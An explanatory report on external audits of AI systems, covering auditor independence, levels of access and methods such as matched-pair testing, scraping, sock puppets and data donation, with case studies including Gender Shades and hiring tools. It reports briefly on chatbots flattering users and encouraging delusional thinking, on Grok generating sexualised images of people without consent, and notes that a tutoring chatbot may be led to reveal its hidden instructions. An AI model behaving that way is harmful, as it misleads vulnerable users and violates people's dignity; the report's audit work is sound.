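# External audits of AI systems: data access, tools and the conditions for a credible audit

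## What an external AI audit is and what an auditor must obtain

In an external audit of an AI system, a body independent of the organisations that built and run the system examines it to answer a stated question or check it against a stated standard. The organisation under examination, whether a company or a public body, is the auditee. The systems include social-media feeds, software that scores job applicants, programs that flag welfare claimants as possible fraudsters, chatbots and the most advanced general-purpose models.

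Companies and governments test their own systems too, but they can miss what they have no reason to look for. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tested face-recognition software regularly for years but began measuring differences between demographic groups only after an outside audit called Gender Shades. The agency had missed that the software could be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

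An audit needs a target, a question or standard, evidence, a judgement, and someone who will act on the judgement. Without the standard, it is hard to tell an audit from ordinary research. Raji and colleagues define an audit as an evaluation of performance relative to expected behaviour, and want that expectation to be narrow. Asking whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act, the US law against housing discrimination, is much better than asking "Is there bias?", because an auditor can work out what evidence would settle the narrower question.

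It is easy to forget that an audit needs someone to act on its findings. *AI auditing* (2024), a survey of audit practice, comes close to including this in its definition, which counts an evaluation as an AI audit if it is independent of the development process and serves the purpose of accountability. But no audit delivers accountability by itself. According to *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026), audits produce information that other people must then understand, use and apply.

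*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, distinguishes between verification, evaluation, assessment and audit. Verification is confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing used in training. Evaluation is measuring or analysing the properties of a system or an organisation, for example with a benchmark. Assessment covers either or both. An audit is a systematic assessment that gives assurance that stated information is accurate or that the auditee meets a standard, which a benchmark score alone does not do.

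The word "audit" comes partly from accounting and quality control and partly from social-science tests for discrimination. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the history of these tests. In the 1970s, the US housing department sponsored large studies in which matched testers of different races looked for homes, and later researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under different names. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed using this method on internet platforms, with computer programs or recruited users as the testers. An accountant comes by appointment and asks to see the books, whereas a tester comes unannounced and sees what any customer sees. Much of the disagreement over what counts as an AI audit seems to depend on which of these two kinds of auditor an author has in mind.

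### Who counts as an outsider

The usual scheme has three kinds of audit. In a first-party or internal audit, an organisation examines its own system. In a second-party audit, the auditor has a contract with the organisation. In a third-party audit, the auditor is independent of it. Authors agree on this outline but disagree on most other points.

Sources disagree on how to classify a consultancy that a developer hires to audit its product. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls it a second-party auditor, because a third party has no contractual relationship with the developer. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call it an "external" auditor and keep "third-party" for regulators, journalists and non-profits that the auditee has not hired. In the convention that Raji and colleagues describe, the consultancy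 can be a third party if it is ostensibly independent and is hired specifically to audit. The second party in that convention is the other side of a contract, such as a public agency checking a product it is buying.

The international quality standard ISO 9000, which the European Union's rail agency reproduces in its glossary entry *Audit*, also puts customers in the second group, and puts certifiers and government agencies in the third. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) counts even a different team within the same organisation as a second party. Raji and colleagues add that, by convention, the work of journalists and academics does not count as an "audit", although they have exposed many of the worst failures.

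An auditor's independence is better treated as a matter of degree that depends on its arrangement with the auditee. Raji and colleagues argue that a third-party audit may be functionally indistinguishable from a company auditing itself if the auditee picks and pays the auditor, decides the scope and the access, and has few obligations to respond to the findings. One of their examples is HireVue, a vendor of interviewing software, which commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. The auditors reviewed documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue also required anyone who wanted to read the results to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

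Contracted auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, the researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock told the US radio programme Marketplace in *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*, while the third-party auditors who do publish have the least access to the system. A reader therefore learns very little from the word "audited" in a vendor's brochure. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a scan of the field that catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations, warns that such claims are difficult to verify whichever kind of auditor did the work.

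### The model and the deployed system

A model is the trained mathematical core that turns an input into an output. People use the deployed system, which combines the model with instructions, filters, retrieved data, an interface and personalisation. An audit of the model alone can easily miss what happens in the deployed system, as in the case of hiring software.

*An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) reports an audit of two products, Humantic AI and Crystal, conducted between November 2020 and September 2021. Both take a résumé or LinkedIn profile and return personality scores, which employers can use to rank candidates. The audit team, which included data scientists, a journalist and a psychologist, tested the products against the vendors' own assumptions. If a vendor treats a résumé and a LinkedIn profile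 as interchangeable, a candidate should get much the same scores from either, and the file format should not matter. Failing such a test is enough to disqualify a tool, though passing would not prove that the scores measure personality or that personality predicts good work.

The auditors recruited 94 graduate students and, as far as possible, varied the inputs one feature at a time. They compared the scores by rank correlation, where 1 means that the candidates keep the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated, and set 0.90 as the minimum acceptable correlation. When they added a LinkedIn link to résumés stripped of other identifying details, Humantic AI's scores with and without the link correlated at between 0.08 and 0.69, depending on the trait. The product was importing information from LinkedIn. It also linked the LinkedIn profile to any email address in the document,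 so a page containing only that address later produced the same personality. In one case it linked a candidate's profile to the email address of someone the candidate had listed as a reference.

About four months separated the two sets of scores, so changes in the software or in people's LinkedIn pages may account for part of the gap. They probably don't account for much of it, because the scores for identical résumés that the auditors submitted 31 days apart correlated at 0.96 or better.

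Crystal gave two candidates scores of about 30 for "Steadiness" when their résumés were in plain text and about 60 when the same résumés were PDFs. Two other candidates scored higher with plain text than with PDFs.

An auditor who receives only the scoring model and a folder of clean text may be unable to test other parts of the system that affect the results. Neither vendor disclosed much about its design, but a LinkedIn lookup, a store of email addresses and a step that extracts text from a PDF are probably outside the model. The model could pass every test while the full system still gave an applicant a different personality result because she pasted a link into her résumé.

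Even an audit of the whole product does not show how customers use it. An employer might interview everyone above a certain match score, or discard all but the top 25 candidates on a single trait, and Rhea and colleagues did not follow the scores through to hiring decisions. Vecchione and colleagues describe a dispute over such a threshold. The American Civil Liberties Union found that Amazon's face-recognition product wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers should have used the 99% confidence threshold it recommended for public safety work. The testers replied that they had used the product's default of 80%. For an audit of what happens to people, the default seems the better choice, unless there is evidence that police departments change it.

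Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor examines one component of a system and draws conclusions about the whole. They also point out that deployed systems keep changing, so a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Four kinds of access

How much of a system an auditor can examine depends on their access to it. The standard terms for describing this access come from software security, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and its activations are the intermediate values it computes while handling a particular input.

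| Kind of access | What the auditor has | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs, nothing more | Test sets, matched comparisons, hand-made attempts to provoke failures |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gives to words | Searches for failures that use those signals as a guide |
| White-box | The ability to inspect or run computations on the model's weights and activations | Stronger automated attacks, study of internal mechanisms, further training that can bring out dormant abilities |
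| Outside-the-box | Access to what surrounds the model: training data, documents, logs, source code and staff | Tracing a fault to the data or to a design decision, checking the developer's own tests |

Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box access" for a useful intermediate arrangement in which the auditor can run any computation on the model but cannot copy its weights.

In at least two places, a row in the table does not include everything in the rows above it. A person with all of a model's weights may know nothing about its training data. White-box access to a model also does not replace black-box access to the product. An ordinary paying customer could discover the LinkedIn problem, though she would struggle to explain why it happened, while someone studying only the weights probably could not discover it. Black-box access does not let an auditor study an input or output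 filter separately from the model.

Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum any auditor should have, partly because the evidence it produces can be clearly attributed to the system under test. They concede that it cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues put more emphasis on its limits. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so testing misses rare failures, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault. Both papers accept that some questions cannot be answered by querying the system alone, but they disagree about how often this is the case. Cen and Alur hold that full access to the development process is frequently unnecessary.

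### What an auditor has to get hold of

Access is only one of the conditions for a credible audit. Raji and colleagues compared audit schemes in fields such as finance, environmental protection, transport and health care, and grouped the differences under five headings: how the scheme selects its targets and scope, how independent the auditors are, what privileges they have, what professional standards bind them, and what must happen after the audit. Every scheme they surveyed gave auditors some way to obtain confidential information, which outside auditors of AI mostly lacked. More broadly, they criticize AI policy for having focused on audits that companies run or commission themselves, and conclude that audits without these institutional arrangements are unlikely to hold anyone to account.

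An individual auditor needs evidence, tools, computing resources, legal permission, independence and an audience able to act on the findings.

In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) use "auditability" to mean the features of a system, and of the organisation around it, that make an audit possible, such as documentation, traceable data and accessible logs. Even an auditor with a legal right of access cannot obtain logs that nobody kept. Rhea and colleagues, who had no legal right of access, created their own evidence from volunteers' résumés.

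They also wrote their own software for comparing the scores and released it for others to use. Auditors often have to build their own tools because, as Sandvig and colleagues foresaw in 2014, a tool built for one platform will not simply work on another, since each has its own interface and rules for opening an account.

How much computing and money an audit needs depends on the auditor's access. Querying a product from outside is one of the cheaper kinds of audit. Subscriptions to the two hiring products cost Rhea and colleagues about $3,000 in all. An auditor who wants to retrain a large model to look for hidden abilities needs hardware that can run and train it, which few universities or charities own.

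An auditor also needs permission to collect data and to publish findings. Raji and colleagues report that New York University researchers studying how Facebook delivers advertisements received a cease-and-desist order, and the German group AlgorithmWatch faced legal threats from Instagram.

An auditor may have to give up some of the other things on the list to stay independent. One week into the hiring audit, Humantic AI realized that its new customers were auditing it and offered to collaborate. Rhea and colleagues declined, to avoid a conflict of interest, which meant giving up a chance to see the company's data and model. They also could not rule out that the company had altered its product after learning of the audit, though they had no reason to think it had.

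An auditor has less control over its audience than over anything else it needs. Raji and colleagues credit outside investigations with successful lawsuits, congressional hearings and the withdrawal or redesign of products, but *AI auditing* finds that kind of impact fairly uncommon. Laws in the United States and the European Union now require outside audits of some systems, which should in principle supply an audience in advance, though this depends on how the laws are drafted. A law New York City passed in 2021 requires employers to obtain audits of automated hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, judges in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

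## Collecting evidence by querying a deployed system from outside

An auditor without a company's invitation or a legal right to its records can still use its product. She can send inputs and keep the outputs, collect outputs that are already public, or open accounts and record what the system shows them. These methods need only black-box access, so the value of the evidence depends heavily on how she chooses inputs and scores results.

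### Sending inputs through a programming interface

Many companies sell access to their models through a programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. An auditor can sign up as a software developer would, write a script that submits her test inputs, and store the answers. If she knows the right answers in advance, she can count the errors for each group of inputs. She can then establish that a product fails more often for some people than for others, but not why, and her findings may not hold for inputs unlike the ones she tested.

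For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial products from outside in April and May 2017. The products, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (as Face++), guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% and 86% of the two existing collections of test photographs they examined, so a product could score well on either while failing on darker faces. So they built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale that the auditors then reduced to "lighter" and "darker". The auditors determined gender from names, titles and appearance, and used only two categories because the products did.

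Over the whole collection, Microsoft's product was wrong for 6.3% of faces, Face++ for 10.0% and IBM's for 12.1%. The errors were spread very unevenly, as the first four columns of figures show.

| Product | Lighter men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
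| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |

Photo quality can't fully explain the differences in error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether better European photographs were responsible by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were of comparable resolution to the European ones and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker women there and no one else. The auditors could not tell whether the cause was skin colour itself, or facial features and styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training data.

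The last column comes from a second audit. The Gender Shades team sent the three companies an anonymised version of the results in December 2017 and named them publicly the following February. For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. All three named companies had released new versions by then. Their error rates for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, while Amazon's and Kairos's error rates were close to those of the named companies a year earlier.

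The publicity probably had a good deal to do with the improvement. Microsoft and IBM both referred to the audit when they announced their updates, and the largest gains were for the group the audit had singled out. But nobody had tested Amazon's or Kairos's systems in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start.

The size of the improvement is less certain, because the published paper contained enough detail for a company to rebuild the test collection and tune its product to it. Error rates also depend on which answers are counted. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker women on its own replica of the test, compared with the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini measured, because IBM counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

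### Changing one attribute at a time

Gender Shades compared photographs of different people, which is why it needed the South African check. A matched-pair test, like the résumé studies of employers, avoids much of this difficulty by changing one attribute and keeping the rest of the input the same. If one version gets worse outputs across many pairs, the changed attribute is very probably the reason.

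Changing only one thing is hard, because a first name can suggest age, class and religion as well as sex. A careful auditor therefore uses several names for each group. Matched pairs also miss discrimination that results from penalizing something more common in one group. Hiring software that marks down career breaks would treat two otherwise identical résumés the same, whatever the names on them, but it would still reject more women if more women have taken breaks. To detect this, the auditor has to compare results for real or realistic groups of applicants, as Gender Shades did with faces.

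### Why chatbots are harder to test than classifiers

A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random from the likely ones, so it can answer a question well and then answer the same question badly a minute later. A face classifier, by contrast, normally gives the same photograph the same label, which is either right or wrong. A single pair of differing answers from a chatbot is therefore weak evidence. Developers who use an API can often reduce the randomness, but ordinary users generally can't, so an auditor who reduces it no longer sees the range of answers those users get.

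Chatbots may also adapt to a user's earlier conversations. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites a study in which identical prompts produced different responses in real people's ChatGPT and Gemini sessions than in direct calls to a model with no memory of the user. Auditors can use a fresh account to keep earlier conversations from affecting the results, but those results only represent what a new user would see.

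Companies can change a chatbot without telling anyone. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) measured how far two versions of ChatGPT encouraged delusional and conspiratorial thinking in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. When they tested the same model name through the API two months apart, the behaviour had completely reversed. An auditor who reports only the model's name and the year does not give readers enough information to interpret the result.

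Rate limits cap how many messages an account can send in a given time. Auditors can stay under the cap by spreading the work over several weeks, but this increases the risk that the system is updated partway through. Spreading it over several accounts adds differences between accounts. Some products have no API, and others have one that behaves differently from the product. Kirgis and colleagues found such differences when they compared ChatGPT's API with its website, where research assistants had to paste in every message by hand.

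*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) discusses the cheaper alternative of building a copy of the chatbot and querying the copy with a program. It describes the tutoring chatbot Khanmigo as a good candidate, since the underlying model is publicly known and users may be able to get it to reveal its hidden instructions. However, the copy may not behave like the original.

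### A matched-pair audit, step by step

Suppose a city runs a chatbot that advises tenants, and an auditor wants to know whether it gives worse advice to people with foreign-sounding names.

She first decides which questions the result should apply to. If she wants to describe ordinary use, she should draw the questions at random from a large collection of real ones, perhaps from a tenants' forum. Suppose she draws 200. She could also write questions designed to make the chatbot fail. That is a good way to find faults, but she couldn't then say how often ordinary tenants run into those faults.

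The auditor makes two versions of each question, identical except for the name at the end, and sends each version five times, for a total of 2,000 queries. The repeats show how much the answers vary when the question stays the same. She sends the queries in random order, because if she sent one group's questions on Monday and the other's on Tuesday, a system update on Monday night could look like discrimination.

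The auditor should keep everything else as constant as she can. She runs the test over a few days from one location, with the chatbot's memory switched off and a new conversation for every query. She saves the exact prompt, the whole reply, the time, the account, the web address and any version label on the screen. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026), which concerns manipulative website design, similarly requires each finding to include web addresses and interface text so that another person can check it by hand. She should also keep refusals and error messages, because discarding refusals would hide whether the chatbot refuses one group more often.

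Before scoring, she removes the names and any greeting from the replies, then shuffles the replies again so that the scorers can't tell which group each one belongs to. The scoring rules should be as concrete as possible, such as checking whether a reply gives the correct deadline for contesting an eviction, because vaguer qualities are hard to score consistently. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, two human graders rated each ChatGPT reply for behaviours such as flattery and escalation, and their scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41. The main results held whichever grader the researchers used, but with agreement that low, a single rating is weak evidence.

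Finally, for each question she averages the five scores for each version and subtracts one average from the other. The mean of the 200 differences is her estimate of the effect of the name. The 2,000 replies are not independent pieces of evidence, because ten of them answer each question. More repeats reduce the random noise within a question, but she needs more questions to cover a wider range of tenants' problems. The number of questions she needs depends on how small a difference she wants to detect.

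### An audit of news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC used several of these precautions, though not matched pairs, when they audited ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to each assistant between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", and the organisers did not choose them for difficulty. Staff used the free versions with default settings, opened a new chat for each question, and asked the assistant to use their own broadcaster's journalism where possible.

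The organisers hid the assistants' names from the 271 journalists, who rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, editorialising and context. The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it. They counted an accuracy problem as "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy problems at 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, while the rates for the other three ranged from 30% to 37%. Most of that gap came from sourcing, where Gemini's rate was 72%. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of the answers about the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

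The comparison between assistants is fairly strong because they all received the same questions. The overall rate is harder to interpret. Each broadcaster put each question to each assistant only once per language, so the audit can't separate differences between languages from random variation. Many broadcasters also lifted the technical blocks that normally keep AI assistants from their articles, so the assistants may have had sources they would normally lack. The raters worked for organisations that want AI companies to treat their journalism better, although project teams rechecked every problem raters had called significant.

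In the BBC's part of the larger audit, 37% of answers had significant problems, down from 51% in a similar test the BBC had run earlier. Some of that fall may come from the choice of questions. The organisers of the larger audit had to choose them further in advance, so they included fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle worst. By the time the EBU published the results in October 2025, OpenAI had replaced the default model in the free version of ChatGPT.

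### Scraping public outputs

An auditor can use test questions to learn what a system would do if asked. If the system's outputs are public, she can instead collect them with a program (scraping) and count the kinds of output the system has produced in response to real users' requests. She doesn't need to write prompts, but she must decide which outputs to collect and how to classify them.

In late December 2025, users of the social network X flooded its chatbot Grok with requests to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the resulting images publicly, so outsiders could count them. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) analysed a sample for AI Forensics, a European non-profit. The New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported the newspaper's own count and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate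 (CCDH), which researches online hate and disinformation.

| Who counted | Images examined | Period | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| The New York Times | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 20,000, chosen at random | 29 December to 8 January | Men, women or children in revealing clothing or a sexual position, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% |

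These figures are closer than they look. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire in the AI Forensics sample, so about 43% of all its images showed women in minimal attire, close to the newspaper's 41%. CCDH used a broader definition and included men and children. In a random sample of 20,000, chance alone would shift a share of 65% by less than one percentage point, so the gap must come mostly from definitions, dates and how each group classified the images.

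All three used AI models for at least part of the classification. AI Forensics used a Google model and checked 100 images by hand, and the newspaper's reporters reviewed a selection. This works well enough for common categories but is riskier for rare ones, such as the 101 sexualised images of likely children that CCDH found in its sample. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, CCDH extrapolated from these to about 23,000 among the 4.6 million images that Grok had made. If the classification had wrongly flagged one in every 400 images in the sample, about half of the 101 would be mistakes. For a category this rare and serious, a person should check every flagged image. Bouchaud did this for images of people who appeared to be 18 or younger and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire.

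Scraping public posts cannot show what users generate in private. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January, after X restricted the feature. Users of Grok's separate website and app could still make much more explicit material. An auditor who watched only the public feed might have concluded that the company had fixed the problem.

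The images also don't show whether the people in them had consented, although simple requests to undress someone in another user's photograph often leave little doubt that they had not. Platforms can also make evidence difficult to collect. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X refused AlgorithmWatch's request for data to study the promotion of "nudify" apps. Platforms' terms of service often forbid scraping.

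### Sock puppets

Auditors cannot scrape a personalised feed from a public page, because only the logged-in user sees it. They can instead use a sock puppet, an automated account that imitates a user. The auditor gives it a profile and rules for how to behave, and it records what the platform shows it. Older sock puppets followed simple scripts, such as watching a fixed list of videos, and were more predictable than real people.

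In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to run the accounts instead. They wrote 14 personas, each with an age, sex, race, education, home city and political outlook drawn from US census and survey data, and opened 80 accounts on X for each, 1,120 in all. Each account was scheduled to browse eight times a day for about ten minutes from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting just after the US presidential election began. OpenAI's GPT-4o read every post in character and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The program logged the post, the choice and the model's reasoning.

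The design separates who a user appears to be from how the user behaves. Real older and younger people differ in what they click on as well as in age, so a difference between their feeds could come from either. Morosini and colleagues kept the persona's instructions the same in all 80 accounts and changed only what X could see. Twenty accounts kept the original profile, twenty had a different birth date, twenty a display name suggesting a different gender, and twenty an internet address in a different place. The quantity they estimated was

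Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

where Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts in the feed, s₁ and s₀ are two visible profiles, E is the average over accounts, and π is the behaviour, which is the same in both terms.

Averaged over all personas, changing age, gender or location had little effect on what X showed. It sometimes had an effect for particular personas, though the direction varied, and about twice as many effects were statistically significant as chance would produce. This is decent evidence that X's system responds to these signals somehow, but roughly half of the significant effects could be flukes, so the results for any one persona are unreliable.

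The accounts also split their time between X's algorithmic feed, "For You", and its chronological feed, "Following". For each kind of post, the researchers divided its share of "For You" by its share of "Following". If political posts made up 30% of "For You" and 20% of "Following", the ratio would be 1.5, an amplification of 50%. They found that the algorithmic feed amplified toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts, while left-leaning posts showed no significant amplification overall and were less common in right-leaning users' algorithmic feeds. Because "For You" also includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, the figure measures the whole effect of switching feeds, not just the effect of ranking.

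Platforms try to detect and suspend automated accounts. The researchers added human-like pauses, created the accounts gradually and gave each one an internet address that matched its supposed location, but X could still lock accounts until they passed an email check. Losing accounts this way would distort the comparison if it affected one group more than another, but the researchers found no sign that it did.

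A more basic doubt is whether GPT-4o behaves like the conservative pensioner it is playing, particularly as its instructions pushed it to act on at least one post in every five. This matters less for the tests of age, gender and location, because any unrealistic behaviour is the same on both sides of the comparison. It matters much more for the findings about political amplification, because X was responding to what these artificial users liked and followed.

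## Collecting evidence from the people who use the system

An auditor who has real users' records does not have to guess how a conservative pensioner, for example, would behave on X. She also gets users' histories with the product, which new accounts and invented personas lack. These histories matter for chatbots as well as feeds, because the safety of advice can depend on who asked for it. Advice to fast carries little risk for a healthy adult but can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, who may have told the chatbot about the disorder weeks earlier.

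*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) measured how often this happens in 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A Google model rated the replies twice, first with only the last few exchanges as context, then with a profile of the user drawn from that person's earlier conversations. In the first pass, it rated about one conversation in five high-risk. Adding the profiles raised that share by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe were now rated unsafe for the person asking. The ratings come from a model rather than a doctor, and ChatGPT may not have had everything in the profile when it answered. Still, an auditor who tests a system with an invented user, such as a woman with an eating disorder, cannot tell from that test how many real users are like her.

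Diakopoulos argues that data from real people makes for a stronger audit of a feed than data from simulated users (sock puppets). However, the auditor cannot hold real people's behaviour constant, as they can with sock puppets, so donated records are better evidence of what people receive than of why they receive it.

### Ways to collect real records

A browser extension is a small program that a volunteer adds to her browser to copy chosen parts of the pages she visits. Screen capture saves a picture of the screen, which helps when the auditor can't read the underlying code, as in many phone apps.

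An auditor can also pay a panel of people to share their records over weeks or months, or buy access to an existing panel. Members of a browsing panel run by the polling company YouGov install an extension or a phone app and earn points for each full month, according to *Exposed* (2025). They can pause it at any time, which probably leaves gaps where their browsing is most private. Auditors can buy chat histories too. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses ChatGPT and Gemini conversations that people sold through the data company Measure Protocol.

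Finally, users can ask a company for a copy of their data and pass it on to auditors. The European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to this copy, and some companies offer a download to everyone. The copy can go back years, whereas a browser extension mainly records what happens after it is installed. The extension used for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), a study of YouTube, also collected some data from the year before.

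### Three projects that recorded social-media feeds

For Citizen Browser, the non-profit newsroom The Markup paid US Facebook users to run a desktop app. According to The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021), the app opened each panelist's account one to three times a day and saved the home page and the pages that recommend groups. Software removed names, photos and comments before any journalist saw the data. The panel had more than 1,000 members at launch, and its *How We Built a Facebook Feed Viewer* reports 2,601 contributors between December 2020 and early March 2021.

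Facebook had told Congress that it would stop recommending political groups, but The Markup (2021) reported that its panelists were still being shown these recommendations. The panel was skewed, but this does little harm to the finding, since a modest number of recommendations is enough to contradict the promise. The Markup had invited a nationally representative sample, but about 95% of the people it approached never completed registration, and the app excluded anyone who used Facebook only on a phone. Among panelists who voted in 2020, about 31% had chosen Donald Trump, compared with 47% of voters nationally.

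The Markup also found that very few news stories about the Capitol riot reached both Trump and Biden voters in the panel. That result is less reliable, because it depends on whether the Trump voters who joined saw much the same news as those who refused. Digiday's *The Markup and Mozilla will track Facebook tracking its (opted-in) users* reports that Facebook later changed its code in a way that made collection difficult for a time. The project ran from 2020 to 2021, according to *Citizen Browser* by Waller, who worked on it.

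New York University's Ad Observatory studied political advertising on Facebook. Facebook's public library of political ads gave little detail on how advertisers chose their audiences, as Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads* notes. The researchers asked more than 6,500 volunteers to install an extension, according to *Facebook disabled NYU researchers' accounts over alleged terms violation* (2021). The extension recorded which political ads Facebook showed the volunteers and how advertisers had targeted those ads. Among other things, the team showed that Facebook sometimes failed to label political ads, according to The Verge's *Facebook's ban of third-party researchers 'deeply concerning'* (2021).

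On 3 August 2021 Facebook announced that it had disabled the researchers' accounts. *Facebook disables accounts used by NYU political advertising researchers* (Washington Square News, 2021) reported that the company accused them of collecting data by "unauthorized means". The Markup noted that Facebook took no action against the extension. But without accounts the team could not use the ad library or CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for tracking public posts. Gizmodo reported that more than two dozen other researchers and journalists also lost access. In *Facebook is obstructing our work on disinformation. Other researchers could be next*, project leaders Edelson and McCoy (2021) wrote that they had to suspend investigations into vaccine misinformation and the attack on the Capitol.

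Facebook justified the suspension on privacy grounds. It said the extension collected usernames and links to profiles, while Edelson said it took data only from people who had agreed to install it, according to First Draft's *Facebook deals another blow to transparency over disinformation*. Facebook's case looks weak. The browser maker Mozilla, which had reviewed the extension, rejected Facebook's argument. Facebook had also cited a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission, which called that claim "inaccurate".

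AlgorithmWatch had a similar dispute over Instagram, which Facebook owned. From March 2020, about 1,500 volunteers installed an extension that copied their feeds. The group concluded that Instagram favoured pictures showing bare skin and that politicians probably reached more people with posts without text. Facebook denied both claims, and AlgorithmWatch conceded that it could not audit the algorithm precisely. The newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung used the same data to show that far-right posts appeared higher in users' feeds.

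In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its ban on automated collection and that the extension collected pictures belonging to people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch answered that its server deleted those pictures on arrival. AlgorithmWatch took Facebook's mention of "more formal engagement" as a threat, ended the project on 13 July and deleted its data. Facebook told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it had not threatened to sue.

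Although the pictures were deleted on arrival, they had already left the volunteer's computer. Several newer tools, including Port and the Data Donation Module, filter the data before upload. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) reviews both. Export files also let the auditor avoid running software on the company's site. But she still depends on the company for what the file contains, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the format can change from one year to the next.

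### One donation study, from recruitment to weighting

The health conversations came from a larger collection, which *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) describes in more detail. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the researchers recruited ChatGPT users through Clickworker, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The job description said that the study collected complete chat histories, that the researchers would never publish the raw conversations, and that participants could withdraw. Participants agreed to these terms on the study website and confirmed that the account was their own. They received a fixed payment for each completed upload, set at or above the local minimum wage for the expected time.

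Participants then used ChatGPT's export feature to download archives of all their saved conversations. Before the archives left their computers, a script in the browser removed names, email addresses and account profiles. Participants uploaded the rest to the university's restricted storage. 1,252 people donated 202,590 conversations.

The next step is cleaning the data, which can change who the study represents. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which uses the same donations, excludes people who had sent ten messages or fewer, leaving 1,057 users. This exclusion is reasonable for studying what long histories reveal about a person, but it would be a poor choice for estimating a typical user's experience.

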